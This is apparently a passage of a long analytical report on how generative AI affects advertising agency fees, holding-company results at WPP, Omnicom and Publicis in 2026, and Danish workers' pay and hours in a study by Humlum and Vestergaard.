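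More agencies report savings from faster work than from fewer jobs. *Faster Work, Smaller Invoice* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Digiday survey of 30 professionals at media agencies, which plan and buy advertising space. 70% said AI had saved costs by making tasks more efficient, but only 17% said it had saved costs by replacing roles. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the gap is wide. Unless the agencies that didn't replace roles sold the freed hours, much of the saving they report may be time they are still paying for.

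### How contracts are changing

Large advertisers began to abandon labour-based fees, which pay agencies for their time, long before ChatGPT. The World Federation of Advertisers (WFA) and the consultancy Agency Mania Solutions surveyed 69 multinational companies that together spend $147 billion on marketing. The use of labour-based fees fell from 54% in 2011 to 33% in 2022 and 17% in 2026, according to More About Advertising's *More clients move to payment by results*. It fell by about two percentage points a year before 2022 and four a year since. AI may have sped up the decline, though the surveys may have covered different companies.

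Over the same 15 years, fixed and output-based fees rose from 20% to 35%. Fees that combine labour with a payment for performance rose from 9% to 23%, and 40% of arrangements still depend at least partly on labour. Only 20% of the companies had changed how they pay agencies in response to AI, while 61% intended to.

Joe Maglio, who runs Cheil Agency Network, said that all its new business was output-based and that it had moved half of its existing clients to output-based fees, according to Digiday's *'We're starting to wonder'*. In March 2026, VoxComm (2026), an international body for agencies, urged agencies to stop relying on selling hours, because AI reduces both hours and fees, and to sell defined solutions to clients' problems instead.

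Other agencies are keeping hourly fees. At Elite Media, most pricing was still hourly when its president spoke to Digiday. Jonathan Healey of the British agency IDHL said his company had considered output-based fees but worried about focusing on "things that are measurable, not things that are meaningful". An agency that charges per banner, for instance, has a reason to recommend more banners.

Forrester's *The AI Cost Center Crisis* proposes a compromise in which agencies charge for an expert's time and the technology the expert uses as a single unit. This would pay for the tools but not necessarily for the lost hours. If the agency in the example added the $300 for tools to its time-based bill at cost, its margin would rise from $3,900 to $4,200, still well short of $6,000. To recover the rest, it would have to charge more for an hour of work with AI than for an hour without it.

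### Who should benefit

Clients' procurement teams tend to see AI as a reason to pay agencies less. Lucinda Peniston-Baines, a consultant who helps clients choose agencies, told Digiday that clients are "expecting [savings] now", while agencies hope to win back some of the margin they have lost over the years. Many clients cannot check whether there is a saving to share. Brand Times' *Multinational Brand Owners Seek Changes to Agency Remuneration Model* reports that in a survey of more than 80 multinationals by the WFA and the consultancy MediaSense, only 28% believed they could see how their agencies made money.

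In interviews by the IPA, the British trade body, for *How is AI reshaping agency economics?*, agencies disagree about who should keep the saving. Rob Baldwin, a finance chief at the advertising group dentsu, objects that demands for lower fees do not account for what agencies spend on technology or what better measurement and faster decisions are worth to a client. Liz Duff, managing director of Mediaplus UK, would rather pass on savings in production and earn a margin from judgement and negotiation. She points out that the industry has wanted to charge for value for the past 20 years, and that clients resist paying for results they cannot audit. Richard Brooks says his employee-owned agency, Kinase, divides efficiency gains between clients and the staff who make the best use of the tools.

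Baldwin's argument about investment is sound, but it justifies a higher price only for a time. If an agency spent $24,000 on a system that saves $2,400 a job, it would recover the money after ten jobs. By then, a rival with similar tools could offer the same work for $12,600 and still earn the old margin of $6,000. The first agency can keep the whole saving only if clients don't ask for other bids, or if they think its work is better.

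Clients can also do the work themselves. Production is most at risk, which matters because it provides much of agencies' income. Darren Woolley, founder of the consultancy TrinityP3, argues in AdNews' *Agencies give away their value and AI is exposing the bill* (2026) that agencies often create value instantly, with an idea, but earn most of their revenue from the long work of carrying it out. If he is right, an agency that lowers its production prices will also need to start charging properly for ideas.

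### Who pays for the tools

Agencies mostly pay for AI themselves. In Forrester and the 4As' 2025 survey, 75% covered the cost of generative AI without passing it on to clients. In 2026, 61% called AI a cost of business, only 6% sold it to clients as a line of business, and another 31% planned to make money from AI agents within two years. The difference between 75% and 61% may mean that more agencies are charging for AI, or it may come from how the two questions were worded.

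AI companies often charge by the token, a small unit of the text or other data that a model processes. Digiday's *Agencies grapple with economics of a new marketing currency* describes how differently agencies handle this cost. Merge passes it on to clients case by case, and Lerma/ lists it on its estimates without a markup. RPA absorbs it because the agency is still testing whether the technology helps its clients. The agency Dept also refuses to pass it on, arguing that a separate charge for tokens makes the skill of the person using the tool look less valuable.

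The agency PMG limits each employee to $50 of tokens a day, which staff rarely reach, according to Digiday. The 70 hours of work in the example would take one employee almost nine days. At that limit, tokens would cost at most about $440, far less than the $2,700 in wages that AI could save. For an agency with ordinary token use like this, the type of fee matters much more than who pays for the tokens.

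AI agents can change that calculation because they use far more tokens than a chatbot. IPA cites a KPMG survey of 2,145 business leaders, nearly half of whom had cut back on AI agents after finding that they cost more than they were worth. Among the 30 media agency professionals in the survey that Brinsa describes, 31% said AI had cost more than they expected and 24% said it had cost less. Agencies that charge fixed prices bear the whole risk of a rise in token prices unless their contracts allow for it.

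### Poland and other countries

AI is as common in Polish agencies as in American ones. *AI w niemal wszystkich agencjach reklamowych* (Wirtualnemedia.pl, 2026) reports on a survey of 65 agencies, with staffs of about a dozen to more than 400, by the Polish agencies' association SAR. In the second quarter of 2026, 98% used AI, 95% generated images with it and 52% were building their own tools. 82% had policies on its use, while two years earlier 85% had not adapted their contracts to AI. Wirtualnemedia.pl reports that AI is also changing agencies' costs and how they bill clients, but the adoption figures, like the American ones, do not show whether agencies earn more.

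According to D&AD's *AI & Creativity Report 2026* (2026), 70% of agencies have not changed what they charge, although AI has made the work faster, and the efficiency gain has gone to clients. D&AD, the British organisation that runs the design and advertising awards of the same name, interviewed 197 creative leaders in 30 countries, for an average of about 25 minutes each. The interviewees included lecturers as well as agency founders, so the 70% is a rough guide at best.

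The conclusion that clients have gained also depends on the meaning of "what they charge". Clients get the saving if agencies bill fewer hours at the same hourly rate, but agencies presumably keep it if they charge the same price per job. Digiday's *Agencies punt budget growth expectations to 2027* (2026) reports that Jay Wilson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, hears from marketing chiefs who are renewing contracts and still see no savings in their fees.

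Both accounts can be true if clients pay the same and get more work. Becky Dainter, finance and commercial director of the British agency WAA Chosen, told the IPA that some of the agency's most skilled AI users seem to produce four times as much as before, but that this has not yet raised sales or profits. She suspects they may simply be "doing more within the same fee". Adam Cleaver, a founder of the agency Collective, said that much of the time saved by generating material quickly is spent correcting it. To address this, his agency gives the AI approved product and brand information that it must follow, similar to the list of brand rules that Clarke and Joffe suggested.

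## WPP, Omnicom and Publicis in 2026

Most agencies do not publish their accounts, but many of the largest belong to holding companies, which report to shareholders every quarter. WPP in London, Omnicom in New York and Publicis in Paris have each introduced AI across their agencies. Their results are an obvious place to check whether savings on single jobs add up to a gain for the whole organisation. In the third quarter of 2026, WPP shrank while Omnicom and Publicis grew.

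### Growth, margins and staff

WPP's preferred measure is revenue less pass-through costs, which are sums it collects from clients and pays to outside suppliers, mainly for media space. This measure fell 2.1% like for like to £2.411 billion in the third quarter, after a 2.8% fall in the second, according to Reuters' *WPP says turnaround on track as third-quarter revenue decline narrows* (2026). Like-for-like growth, which Omnicom and Publicis call organic growth, excludes the effects of acquisitions, disposals and currency changes.

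Omnicom's "core" revenue grew 7.2% organically, according to EconoTimes' *Omnicom Posts 18.2% Core Adjusted EBITA Margin as Revenue Grows* (2026). Core revenue excludes businesses Omnicom has sold or is trying to sell. The comparison with 2025 includes Interpublic, a rival holding company Omnicom bought that November. Publicis grew 5%, according to MediaPost's *Publicis Grew 5% In Q3, Maintains Full-Year Outlook* (2026).

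| Third quarter of 2026 | WPP | Omnicom | Publicis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue measure | Revenue less pass-through costs | Core revenue, including some payments to suppliers | Net revenue, after pass-through costs |
| Growth | −2.1% | +7.2% | +5% |
| Profit margin | 12% to 13%, forecast for the full year | 18.2%, core businesses only | Published every six months |

Whether revenue rises or falls can depend on how it is measured. Koopman (2026), in *WPP sales return to growth as Cindy Rose's turnaround gathers pace*, reports that WPP's total revenue rose 0.5% to £3.27 billion. But revenue less pass-through costs, which is what WPP keeps for its own work, fell. Pass-through costs, which go to suppliers, were about £860 million, up about 7% from £800 million in WPP's *Third Quarter Trading Update 2025* (2025). Revenue less pass-through costs had already fallen 5.9% in the third quarter of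 2025, so after two years of decline it was about 8% lower.

The margins are even harder to compare, because Omnicom divides its profit by total revenue, while WPP and Publicis divide theirs by revenue after pass-through costs. In its results for 2025, Omnicom (2026) reported an adjusted profit of $2.7 billion on revenue of $17.3 billion, a margin of 15.6%. But $4.9 billion of that revenue covered payments to outside suppliers, travel and other expenses that Omnicom billed to clients. If Omnicom excluded this amount from revenue, its margin would be almost 22%.

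Omnicom's adjusted margin for 2025 leaves out $1.2 billion in reorganisation costs, as well as costs and losses connected with the Interpublic purchase. With these included, operating income was only 2.6% of revenue. The adjusted margin therefore reflects the wages Omnicom saves by cutting a job, but not the severance it pays.

Holding companies usually publish staff numbers with their annual or half-year results, not in the third quarter. Anyone who wants revenue per employee for that quarter has to divide its revenue by an older headcount. The result is less reliable here than it would be for a stable company, because Omnicom was merging two workforces and cutting jobs, and WPP was reorganising its agencies.

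### Creative work and media buying

Most of the savings in the interviews, experiments and case studies came from creative work and production. Media buying can grow or shrink for other reasons and is large enough to determine a group's total.

WPP gives the clearest breakdown. According to Koopman, WPP's media business grew 0.3% in the third quarter, its production business grew 2.5% and its creative agencies shrank 5.1%. Manifest Media's *WPP global revenue for third quarter drops by 8.4%* reports that media revenue fell 5.7% in the third quarter of 2025, partly because clients in the United States and Britain had left. Even after the 0.3% rise, media revenue was more than 5% below its level two years earlier.

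The 2.5% rise in revenue at WPP's production business does not show whether AI is bringing in more work, because WPP does not give a price for a typical piece. If AI had cut that price by 15%, the business would have had to sell about 21% more pieces to achieve the same revenue growth (1.025 ÷ 0.85 = 1.21). If prices had not changed, it would have sold only 2.5% more.

Some of the growth may also come from work that the creative agencies used to do. According to More About Advertising's *WPP's bets around managed decline are, so far, paying off* (2026), WPP, like others, now bundles much creative work into production, and clients increasingly go straight to production. If a job worth 2 moves from a creative agency with revenue of 100 to a production business in the same group with revenue of 50, creative revenue falls by 2% and production revenue rises by 4%, but the group's total revenue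 is unchanged.

Publicis groups media, online shopping services, customer databases and influencer marketing as "connected media". MediaPost reports that this category provided 62% of net revenue and grew by a high single-digit percentage. If that means 7% to 9%, and Publicis measured it the same way as its 5% total growth, the change in the other 38% of the business was between a 1% fall and a 2% rise. This 38% includes technology consulting as well as the creative agencies, so either could have done much better or worse than the average.

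Omnicom's breakdown is less useful because it combines media with advertising. The combined category provided 58% of revenue in 2025. In the third quarter, before the merger, it grew 9.1% while the whole group grew 2.6%, according to afaqs!'s *Omnicom reports $4 billion Q3 revenue*. If the category's share that quarter was close to 58%, the rest of Omnicom's business, such as public relations and healthcare marketing, shrank by about 5%. Media could account for all of the category's growth, with creative work flat or falling.

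WPP's creative agencies are therefore the only creative business here with a published growth rate of its own, and their 5.1% fall is difficult to interpret. Koopman attributes it to clients spending less. Revenue would also fall if the agencies charged less for the same amount of work, or if clients made more of their own material.

### What the groups say about AI

In their comments on recent results, the groups present AI more as a reason for clients to spend than as a way to cut costs. WPP's chief executive, Cindy Rose, said in October that demand for its AI-enabled services "remains healthy", according to More About Advertising. MediaPost's *Publicis Q3* (2026) quotes Publicis's chief executive, Arthur Sadoun, as saying that clients feel an urgency to spend on marketing but are making "more measured investments" in using AI to change how their companies work. Neither statement includes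 a figure for savings from AI.

WPP has published percentages elsewhere, such as the time savings of 50% to 70% reported on Google's website. These come from selected work, and WPP does not say how much of its revenue such work represents. If staff spend 10% of their hours on such work, a 60% saving frees 6% of all hours. If they spend 1%, it frees 0.6%, which is too small to detect in a quarterly report.

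Omnicom has maintained that clients who save money through AI will spend it on more marketing. This assumes that Omnicom shares the savings with them. In February 2026, an analyst asked the chief executive, John Wren, whether he still expected this. According to *RE: Omnicom results* (2026), an anonymous post that copies a news report to an investors' forum, Wren did not withdraw the claim but said that his "position evolves every day", as generative AI does.

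According to the same post, some of Omnicom's AI tools automate manual tasks, which could raise margins and eventually replace some roles. Paolo Yuvienco, Omnicom's technology chief, objected to the idea that AI is only for doing the same work with fewer people, saying it also lets Omnicom do more. Both uses could raise productivity, but only doing the same work with fewer people would reduce the wage bill.

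Even if Wren is right that clients reinvest their savings, Omnicom may not get the money back. Suppose AI lets Omnicom charge a client $100 less for production. The client can keep the $100, spend it on media or order more production. If the client spends it on media and Omnicom buys only as the client's agent, Omnicom's revenue is its fee, say $5. If Omnicom buys the media itself and resells it to the client, its revenue is the full $100, but it pays, say, $85 to the media owner and keeps $15.

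| What the client does with the $100 | Change in Omnicom's revenue | Change after paying media owners |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | −$100 | −$100 |
| Buys media, with Omnicom as agent | −$95 | −$95 |
| Buys media that Omnicom resells | None | −$85 |
| Orders more production | None | None |

In the last three cases, Omnicom could truthfully say that the client had reinvested the saving in marketing, but only in the last would Omnicom's staff have as much paid work as at the old price. When Omnicom resells media, its total revenue does not change, although most of the money now goes to a television channel or website. When Klarna's marketing department saved money on agencies and production, it spent the saving on media.

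Omnicom's 7.2% growth is consistent with Wren's original position but does not confirm it, because new clients, or existing clients with rising sales, could also have produced the growth. A better test would follow clients whose production became cheaper and compare what each paid Omnicom for all its services before and after the change.

### Mergers, lost clients and disposals

Omnicom is the clearest example of how a merger can hide AI's effect on profits. Its core margin rose from 16.2% to 18.2% in a year, which Omnicom attributed to revenue growth and cost savings from the merger, according to EconoTimes. Adding a more profitable company does not by itself explain the rise, because Omnicom (2025) had reported a margin of 16.1% on its own for the earlier quarter.

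The planned merger savings are large enough to account for the whole increase in profit. Omnicom expects them to reach $900 million in 2026, an average of $225 million a quarter, while core adjusted profit rose by about $190 million between the two third quarters. The extra revenue would also have added about $66 million to profit at the old margin. The savings and extra revenue together would have raised profit by around $290 million, $100 million more than the actual increase, so either the merger savings were below their quarterly average or other costs rose. AI may also have saved money, but the results provide no evidence that it did.

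Omnicom's savings target for later years is $1.5 billion a year, twice its original estimate. It expects to save $1 billion of this on labour by removing duplicated work, according to AllMind's *OMC Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The businesses Omnicom is keeping had revenue of $23.1 billion in the year to September 2025, so saving $1.5 billion would raise their margin by about 6.5 percentage points if nothing else changed and Omnicom passed none of the savings on to clients.

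Some of these merger savings may nevertheless depend on AI. If Omnicom and Interpublic each had a production team of 50 people, for example, the combined team might need 85 people without AI but only 70 with it. Omnicom could report all 30 job cuts as merger savings, even though 15 of them would have been impossible without AI. An outsider who knew only the total number of cuts could not tell how many depended on AI.

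WPP has the opposite problem, because lost clients can make an efficient group look inefficient. Manifest Media reports that WPP had lost more media clients from the start of October 2025. WPP's *First Quarter 2026 Trading Update* (2026) warned in April that it would "take time to outpace historical losses". When a client leaves, its fees stop at once, but the people who worked for it may stay for months. Suppose WPP loses 5% of its revenue and cuts 5% of its staff six months later. Revenue per employee falls by 5%, then returns to its old level. A comparison of only the quarters before and after the staff cuts would show a rise of about 5%.

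Organic growth does not remove this effect, since it corrects for companies a group buys and sells but not for clients it wins and loses. WPP and Omnicom were the main winners when Coca-Cola reviewed its agencies in 2026, according to MediaPost's *Omnicom Stock Rises On Q3 Results, Coke Media Win* (2026). When work moves from one group to another, it raises the winner's organic growth and lowers the loser's, even if both do the work in the same way. AI may help a group win such a review, but the group would then gain market share without the industry producing any more.

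WPP's clients and its reorganisation add to the uncertainty. More About Advertising points out that many of WPP's clients make packaged consumer goods, and that slow sales growth limits their marketing spending. Rose's three-year plan, Elevate28, is meant to simplify the group and cut costs, and Koopman's article refers to a £500 million savings plan. If WPP saved that much every year, the saving would be about 5% of annual revenue less pass-through costs, at the third quarter's rate. WPP's margin could therefore rise by several points because it had closed offices and merged agencies, even if advertisements took just as long to make.

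A group can also look more productive after selling its weakest businesses, even if no remaining employee works differently. AllMind's transcript shows that Omnicom told investors in February it had already sold or left businesses with annual revenue of more than $800 million, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Omnicom Q3 2026* (2026) reports that a few more disposals were still to come. The core figures leave out these businesses, which had about $410 million of revenue in the third quarter. Omnicom has good reasons to report on the company it intends to keep, but if the excluded revenue had been 10% higher a year earlier on a comparable basis, including it would reduce Omnicom's total growth from 7.3% to about 6%.

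### How revenue per employee misleads

Revenue per employee is easy to calculate and, unlike organic growth, takes the number of staff into account. But it can understate a productivity gain from AI if prices fall, as in the earlier example of the radio advertisements. If AI raises output per employee by 20% and competition lowers prices by 15%, revenue per employee rises by only 2% (1.20 × 0.85 = 1.02).

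The next table compares this with three changes in which nobody becomes more productive. Each starts with an invented group that has 1,000 employees and yearly revenue of $150 million, or $150,000 per employee. In the last row, the group buys another company of the same size on 1 December and counts its employees at the end of the year.

| What happens | Revenue | Employees | Revenue per employee | Real change in output per worker |
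|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per employee rises 20%, prices fall 15% | $153 million | 1,000 | $153,000 (+2%) | +20% |
| 200 jobs move to an outside supplier | $150 million | 800 | $187,500 (+25%) | None |
| Group sells a division with 200 staff and $20 million of revenue | $130 million | 800 | $162,500 (+8%) | None |
| Group buys a company of its own size on 1 December | $162.5 million | 2,000 | $81,250 (−46%) | None |

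The only real improvement changes revenue per employee the least, and the merger changes it the most. In the year after the merger, revenue per employee would return to $150,000, an apparent rise of 85%. Omnicom closed its purchase of Interpublic on 26 November 2025, so its 2025 revenue includes only about one month of Interpublic's business. Dividing that revenue by the year-end headcount gives a figure that is far too low, which will make 2026 look like an impressive recovery.

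Outsourcing is easier to correct for if a group publishes what it pays suppliers. In the second row, suppose the supplier charges $30 million for the work of 200 people. Subtracting this leaves $120 million for 800 employees, or $150,000 each, the same as before. If the supplier charged only $20 million because its wages were lower, the corrected figure would still rise to $162,500. The correction removes the whole apparent rise only when the supplier charges as much per worker as the group used to earn per employee.

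Omnicom's 2025 accounts allow a similar check on real figures, using pay instead of headcount. Revenue rose 10.1%, while salaries and related costs, which include freelancers, rose 4.5%. Revenue per dollar of pay therefore rose about 5%. But payments to suppliers for services rose 22.8%, partly because of growth in media and events. Excluding these payments and the expenses billed to clients, revenue rose only about 6%, and revenue per dollar of pay rose 1.5%.

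More than two-thirds of the apparent improvement came from money that passed through Omnicom to other firms. The remaining 1.5% doesn't measure AI's effect either, because it includes a month of Interpublic's business and average pay may have changed. Counting freelancers in pay has one advantage over using headcount. If an agency dismisses a designer and hires the same person back as a freelancer, revenue per employee usually rises, but revenue per dollar of pay changes only if the freelancer costs more or less than the employee did.

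### What the groups could disclose

To measure the change in productivity, a holding company would need to publish hours and prices for the same kind of work over time, in agencies it owned throughout the period. The hours would have to include those worked by freelancers and suppliers. For prices, the group could report each year what clients paid for some standard jobs, such as adapting a finished poster to ten screen sizes or making a 15-second product video.

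Suppose a production business's revenue rose by 2.5%, its prices fell by 15% and its total hours fell by 10%. Its output would have risen by about 21%, and its output per hour by 34%. If prices had stayed the same, output per hour would have risen by only 14%. The group could report the same revenue growth and cut in hours in both cases.

Even these figures would not show how much of the improvement came from AI, since better management or easier jobs could also reduce hours. A large group could find out by giving a new tool to some randomly chosen offices several months before the others. It could then compare the hours each office spent on standard jobs, including corrections, and deduct the cost of the tool from the value of any time saved. The offices would have to handle similar work, and the group would need to check that the faster ones were not accepting lower quality or sending more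 work to suppliers.

For clients that stay throughout the test, the group could also report how much their fees changed for the same work, how much extra work they ordered, and how much more they spent on media. This would help settle Wren's question about clients. Agencies that charge for time already record hours by client, so some of the data should exist. But if the group published its price cuts, other clients would know how large a cut to ask for when they renew their contracts.

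## Danish workers and workplaces in administrative records

Records of individual workers allow a closer comparison than a holding company's accounts, which combine the effects of AI with those of mergers, lost clients and disposals. Researchers can compare people who use AI with people in the same occupation who do not. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked such records in Denmark to a survey of about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations, including marketing professionals and journalists. Users said that AI chatbots saved them an average of 3% of their working hours. Two years after the release of ChatGPT, neither their pay nor their recorded hours had measurably changed.

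Humlum and Vestergaard first circulated the study in April 2025 as *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, with records up to June 2024. The March 2026 version adds six months of records and more detail on how work changed inside firms.

### The survey and the records

Statistics Denmark can write to every Dane through a digital mailbox. In late 2024 it invited 115,000 people to answer questions about chatbots. They worked in marketing, journalism, accounting, customer support, financial advice, human resources, IT support, law, office administration, software development and teaching. The researchers chose workplaces at random and, in all but the largest, invited everyone in the relevant occupation, which later let them compare colleagues' answers. About 22% of those invited completed the questionnaire. A similar survey a year earlier had identified early users.

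People who answer a survey about AI may be more enthusiastic about AI than people who don't. To check, Humlum and Vestergaard randomly varied the lottery prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes attracted more people, but the additional respondents used chatbots about as much as the rest, so enthusiasm for AI probably did not distort the sample much.

The questionnaire asked which chatbots people had used for work, how often, and how much time they saved on the days they used them. It also asked whether their employer encouraged, allowed without encouraging, or banned chatbots, and whether it had its own chatbot or had arranged training. About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged use, and only 6% reported a ban. Humlum and Vestergaard then matched the answers to monthly tax authority records of each person's earnings, hours, occupation and employer, which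 do not rely on workers' memory.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

Chatbot users earned more than non-users of similar age and experience in the same occupation. The gap was about 9% for users whose employers encouraged chatbots and 4% for other users. But the gaps were already there before ChatGPT existed, so chatbots cannot have caused them. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared changes in pay, a method called difference-in-differences:

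Effect = (change in users' pay since November 2022) − (change in non-users' pay over the same period)

If the pay of both groups rises by 8%, the estimated effect is zero, even if users earned more to begin with. The method assumes both groups' pay would have grown at the same rate without chatbots. But users' pay was already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT, so the main estimates also remove each group's earlier trend.

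The comparison group for workers was people who did not use chatbots and whose employers did not encourage chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard also compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with workplaces that did not, looking at changes in employment, wage bills, hiring and departures.

The average effects on pay, hours and employment were all close to zero, and their 95% confidence intervals exclude changes larger than 2%. For someone who earns 40,000 kroner a month, chatbots could have raised or lowered pay by up to about 800 kroner without the study detecting it. The study's 2025 version excluded effects above 1%, but it made one estimate for the whole period after ChatGPT's release, while the newer version estimates 2023 and 2024 separately.

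### What marketing professionals and journalists reported

Marketing professionals reported the largest time savings of the 11 occupations, and journalists reported slightly below-average savings. The table covers only people who had used chatbots at work, and its last two rows cover only those who said they saved time.

| | Marketing professionals | Journalists | All 11 occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
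| Saved time | 90% | 67% | 76% |
| Saved over an hour on days of use | 33% | 11% | 16% |
| Improved the quality of their work | 70% | 39% | 53% |
| Average saving, as a share of all working hours | 6.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| Would spend saved time on other tasks | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| Would do more of the same task | 34% | 29% | 29% |

To calculate the average saving, Humlum and Vestergaard counted "more than an hour" as 90 minutes and averaged it over all workdays, including those when the person did not use a chatbot. Someone who saves 90 minutes once a week therefore saves 18 minutes per eight-hour day, or 3.75%. In a 40-hour week, the average saving is just under two and a half hours for marketing professionals and one hour for journalists.

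These savings are far smaller than the 40% cut in writing time in Noy and Zhang's experiment, partly because people use chatbots for only a small part of their work. In the 2025 version, Humlum and Vestergaard report that the typical user turned to a chatbot every third or fourth day, and used it for only 5% to 6% of working hours on those days.

Humlum and Vestergaard write that 85% of users move the time they save to other tasks, but the questionnaire asked what people would "expect" to do if a chatbot saved them time, which may differ from what they actually do. Fewer than 10% chose longer breaks or more leisure, and others may have been reluctant to admit to either.

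Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. In the 2025 version, 8.4% of all workers, including some who never used chatbots, said that AI had created new tasks for them. In the 2026 version, about 42% of the new AI-related tasks involve producing material or ideas, 35% involve checking AI output or enforcing rules on its use, and 26% involve fitting AI into existing work. Marketing professionals described prompting a chatbot for copy and product descriptions. They also described reviewing the results for quality and consistency with the brand, which is repair work. Journalists described checking facts in AI text.

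Humlum and Vestergaard argue that firms absorb AI by reorganising tasks, which would explain why saved time does not appear as shorter hours. Users who reported larger savings were more likely to report new tasks. But this does not show that the new tasks were worth the time they took, and some of them, such as writing a policy on chatbots, may be needed only once.

### How much of the saving reached pay

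The study can exclude a 3% rise in users' pay, which would have matched the time they reported saving, but it cannot exclude a rise of half that size, 1.5%. There was also no detectable increase in pay for people who used chatbots every day or who saved more than an hour on the days they used them.

Estimates from the records are much less precise for single occupations. In the 2025 version, they could generally rule out only effects above 6%, which is about the entire time saving that marketing professionals reported. The 2026 version finds no significant change in marketing professionals' pay. Its chart of results by occupation leaves out journalists, only about 325 of whom completed the 2024 survey.

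Workers' own answers are more informative here. Among marketing professionals who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement, 95.5% said AI had not affected their pay, and the average reported effect was a rise of 0.4%. In the 2025 version, the same group reported saving 6.8% of their hours, so the pay rise equalled about 6% of the time saved. This fits the 2025 estimate that workers in all 11 occupations received between 3% and 7% of their productivity gains as higher earnings. Journalists whose employers encouraged chatbot use reported a very small average fall in pay.

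Rigid pay scales are a possible explanation, since collective agreements cover 81% of Danish workers, but many of these agreements leave pay to negotiation within the firm. This is how pay is set for 71% of the marketing professionals under an agreement and 46% of journalists, while the other 54% of journalists negotiate above an agreed minimum. Central agreements set pay for 96% of teachers, yet marketing professionals and software developers, who reported much larger time savings, did no better on pay than teachers. Wide confidence intervals make this comparison weak, but pay in these occupations is clearly not frozen, and most workers negotiate it every year.

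Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some workers may accept the same pay because chatbots make their jobs easier or more interesting. Workers may also overestimate the time they save. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that overestimation is the whole explanation, because the same workers recognise that their pay has not changed. But workers can check their pay on a payslip and still misjudge the time they save, because they have no record of how long a press release would have taken without ChatGPT.

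Occupation was the one outcome that changed. By December 2024, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new one, most clearly in IT support. Chatbots may help people do unfamiliar work, or people who have just changed jobs may find chatbots especially useful. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but people often change jobs for better pay, so chatbots may account for little of this difference.

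### Employer encouragement and individual skill

Workers whose employers support chatbot use use chatbots more and report larger benefits. The table compares otherwise similar workers in the same occupations. "Full support" means the employer encourages chatbot use, provides a company chatbot and offers training. Some percentages are approximate because they combine published estimates.

| | No support | Encouragement only | Full support |
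|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who have used chatbots at work | 41% | 76% | 93% |
| Workers who use them daily | 7% | 18% | 28% |
| Users who save time | 70% | 79% | 82% |
| Users who save over an hour on days of use | 15% | 18% | 19% |
| Users with new tasks | 8% | 12% | 18% |

Without support, 41% of workers use chatbots, and 15% of those users save more than an hour on the days they use them, which is about 6% of all workers. With full support, 93% use chatbots and 19% of users save that much, or about 18% of all workers. Most of the difference comes from the number of users, since the share of workers who use chatbots more than doubles, while the share of users who save more than an hour rises by only about a quarter.

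Training on its own does not seem to help users save time. Users with training but no encouragement were 6.5 percentage points less likely to report saving any time than users with no support. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that such courses may aim to prevent misuse rather than speed up work.

Employers chose whether to encourage chatbots, so those that did may simply have staff who are better at using them. This is less of a concern because similar firms often had very different policies. Firm age, size, productivity and ownership together explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. The average saving per user was also higher with encouragement, although encouragement should bring in less enthusiastic users and so lower the average.

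A harder problem is that people who get a lot out of ChatGPT may be more likely to notice or remember their employer's encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard tested this by replacing each worker's answer about encouragement with the answers of colleagues at the same workplace. The link between encouragement and use rose from 36 to 73 percentage points, and the link with new tasks from 4.5 to 10.7 points. But the link with saving time fell from 10 points to about 5 and was no longer statistically significant.

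An employer's policy therefore seems to have a clearer effect on who uses AI and what new work it creates than on how much time each user saves. That saving may depend more on the person and the task, as it did for the art director who spent about a year learning what to give Photoshop's AI. A firm can still increase its total saving by persuading more people to start using AI.

### Jobs at workplaces that encourage AI

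Encouraging chatbot use had no detectable effect on the number of people a workplace employed, and the study rules out changes larger than 2%. Encouragement raises the share of workers who use chatbots by about 35 percentage points. If the extra users save 3% of their hours, a workplace that encourages chatbots saves only about 1% more of its total hours than one that doesn't (0.35 × 3%). The study could not have detected a staff cut of that size, so it is limited evidence that the time saved did not reduce employment.

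Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, reach a similar conclusion about the United States, where workers report saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. They recalculated two comparisons of employment in more and less exposed occupations. Neither showed a clear fall in employment, but under the main assumptions, neither could rule out that all the reported savings had turned into lost employment.

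In the Danish study, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell in several of the 11 occupations, including marketing and journalism. Across all 11, their share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that workplaces encouraging chatbot use can account for at most 0.14 points of this, or less than a quarter. They suggest that the rest may be due to the wider economy, or to an indirect effect of AI, in which firms stopped hiring because they expected it to replace staff.

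The groups of creative workers are small. Denmark had 1,470 marketing professionals and 532 journalists in this age group in October 2022, so a net loss of 53 would reduce employment among young journalists by 10%.

American payroll data show a larger fall. An August 2026 revision of a study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 19% employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, according to Meng and Chen. That figure covers many occupations, so it does not show what happened in agencies. The American study also measures whether AI could do parts of a job, while the Danish study measures whether employers encouraged workers to use chatbots.

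An American study that separates firms by AI adoption conflicts directly with the Danish findings. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found junior employment falling relative to senior employment in firms that adopted AI, mainly because the firms hired fewer juniors. But they identified adopters from job advertisements that mentioned generative AI skills. A firm that recruits AI specialists may be changing its work far more than one that tells its staff to try ChatGPT, so both results could be correct.

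For media work, *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) examines job advertisements at newspaper publishers. As generative AI spread, advertisements for writers, editors and similar staff did not collapse, and they declined more slowly than those for other roles. This suggests that publishers had not begun to replace newsroom staff on a large scale, though advertisements do not show whether anyone was hired.

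### What pay and hours leave out

The Danish survey asked about chatbots that "read and write text". It did not ask about image generators, AI voices or the tools in Photoshop, and its 11 occupations did not include graphic designers or art directors. The study would therefore miss a saving like the one from the shop voices, even if it had happened in Denmark. The pay records also cover employees but not freelancers. If a marketing department stopped hiring freelance illustrators, its own staff's pay and hours could stay the same.

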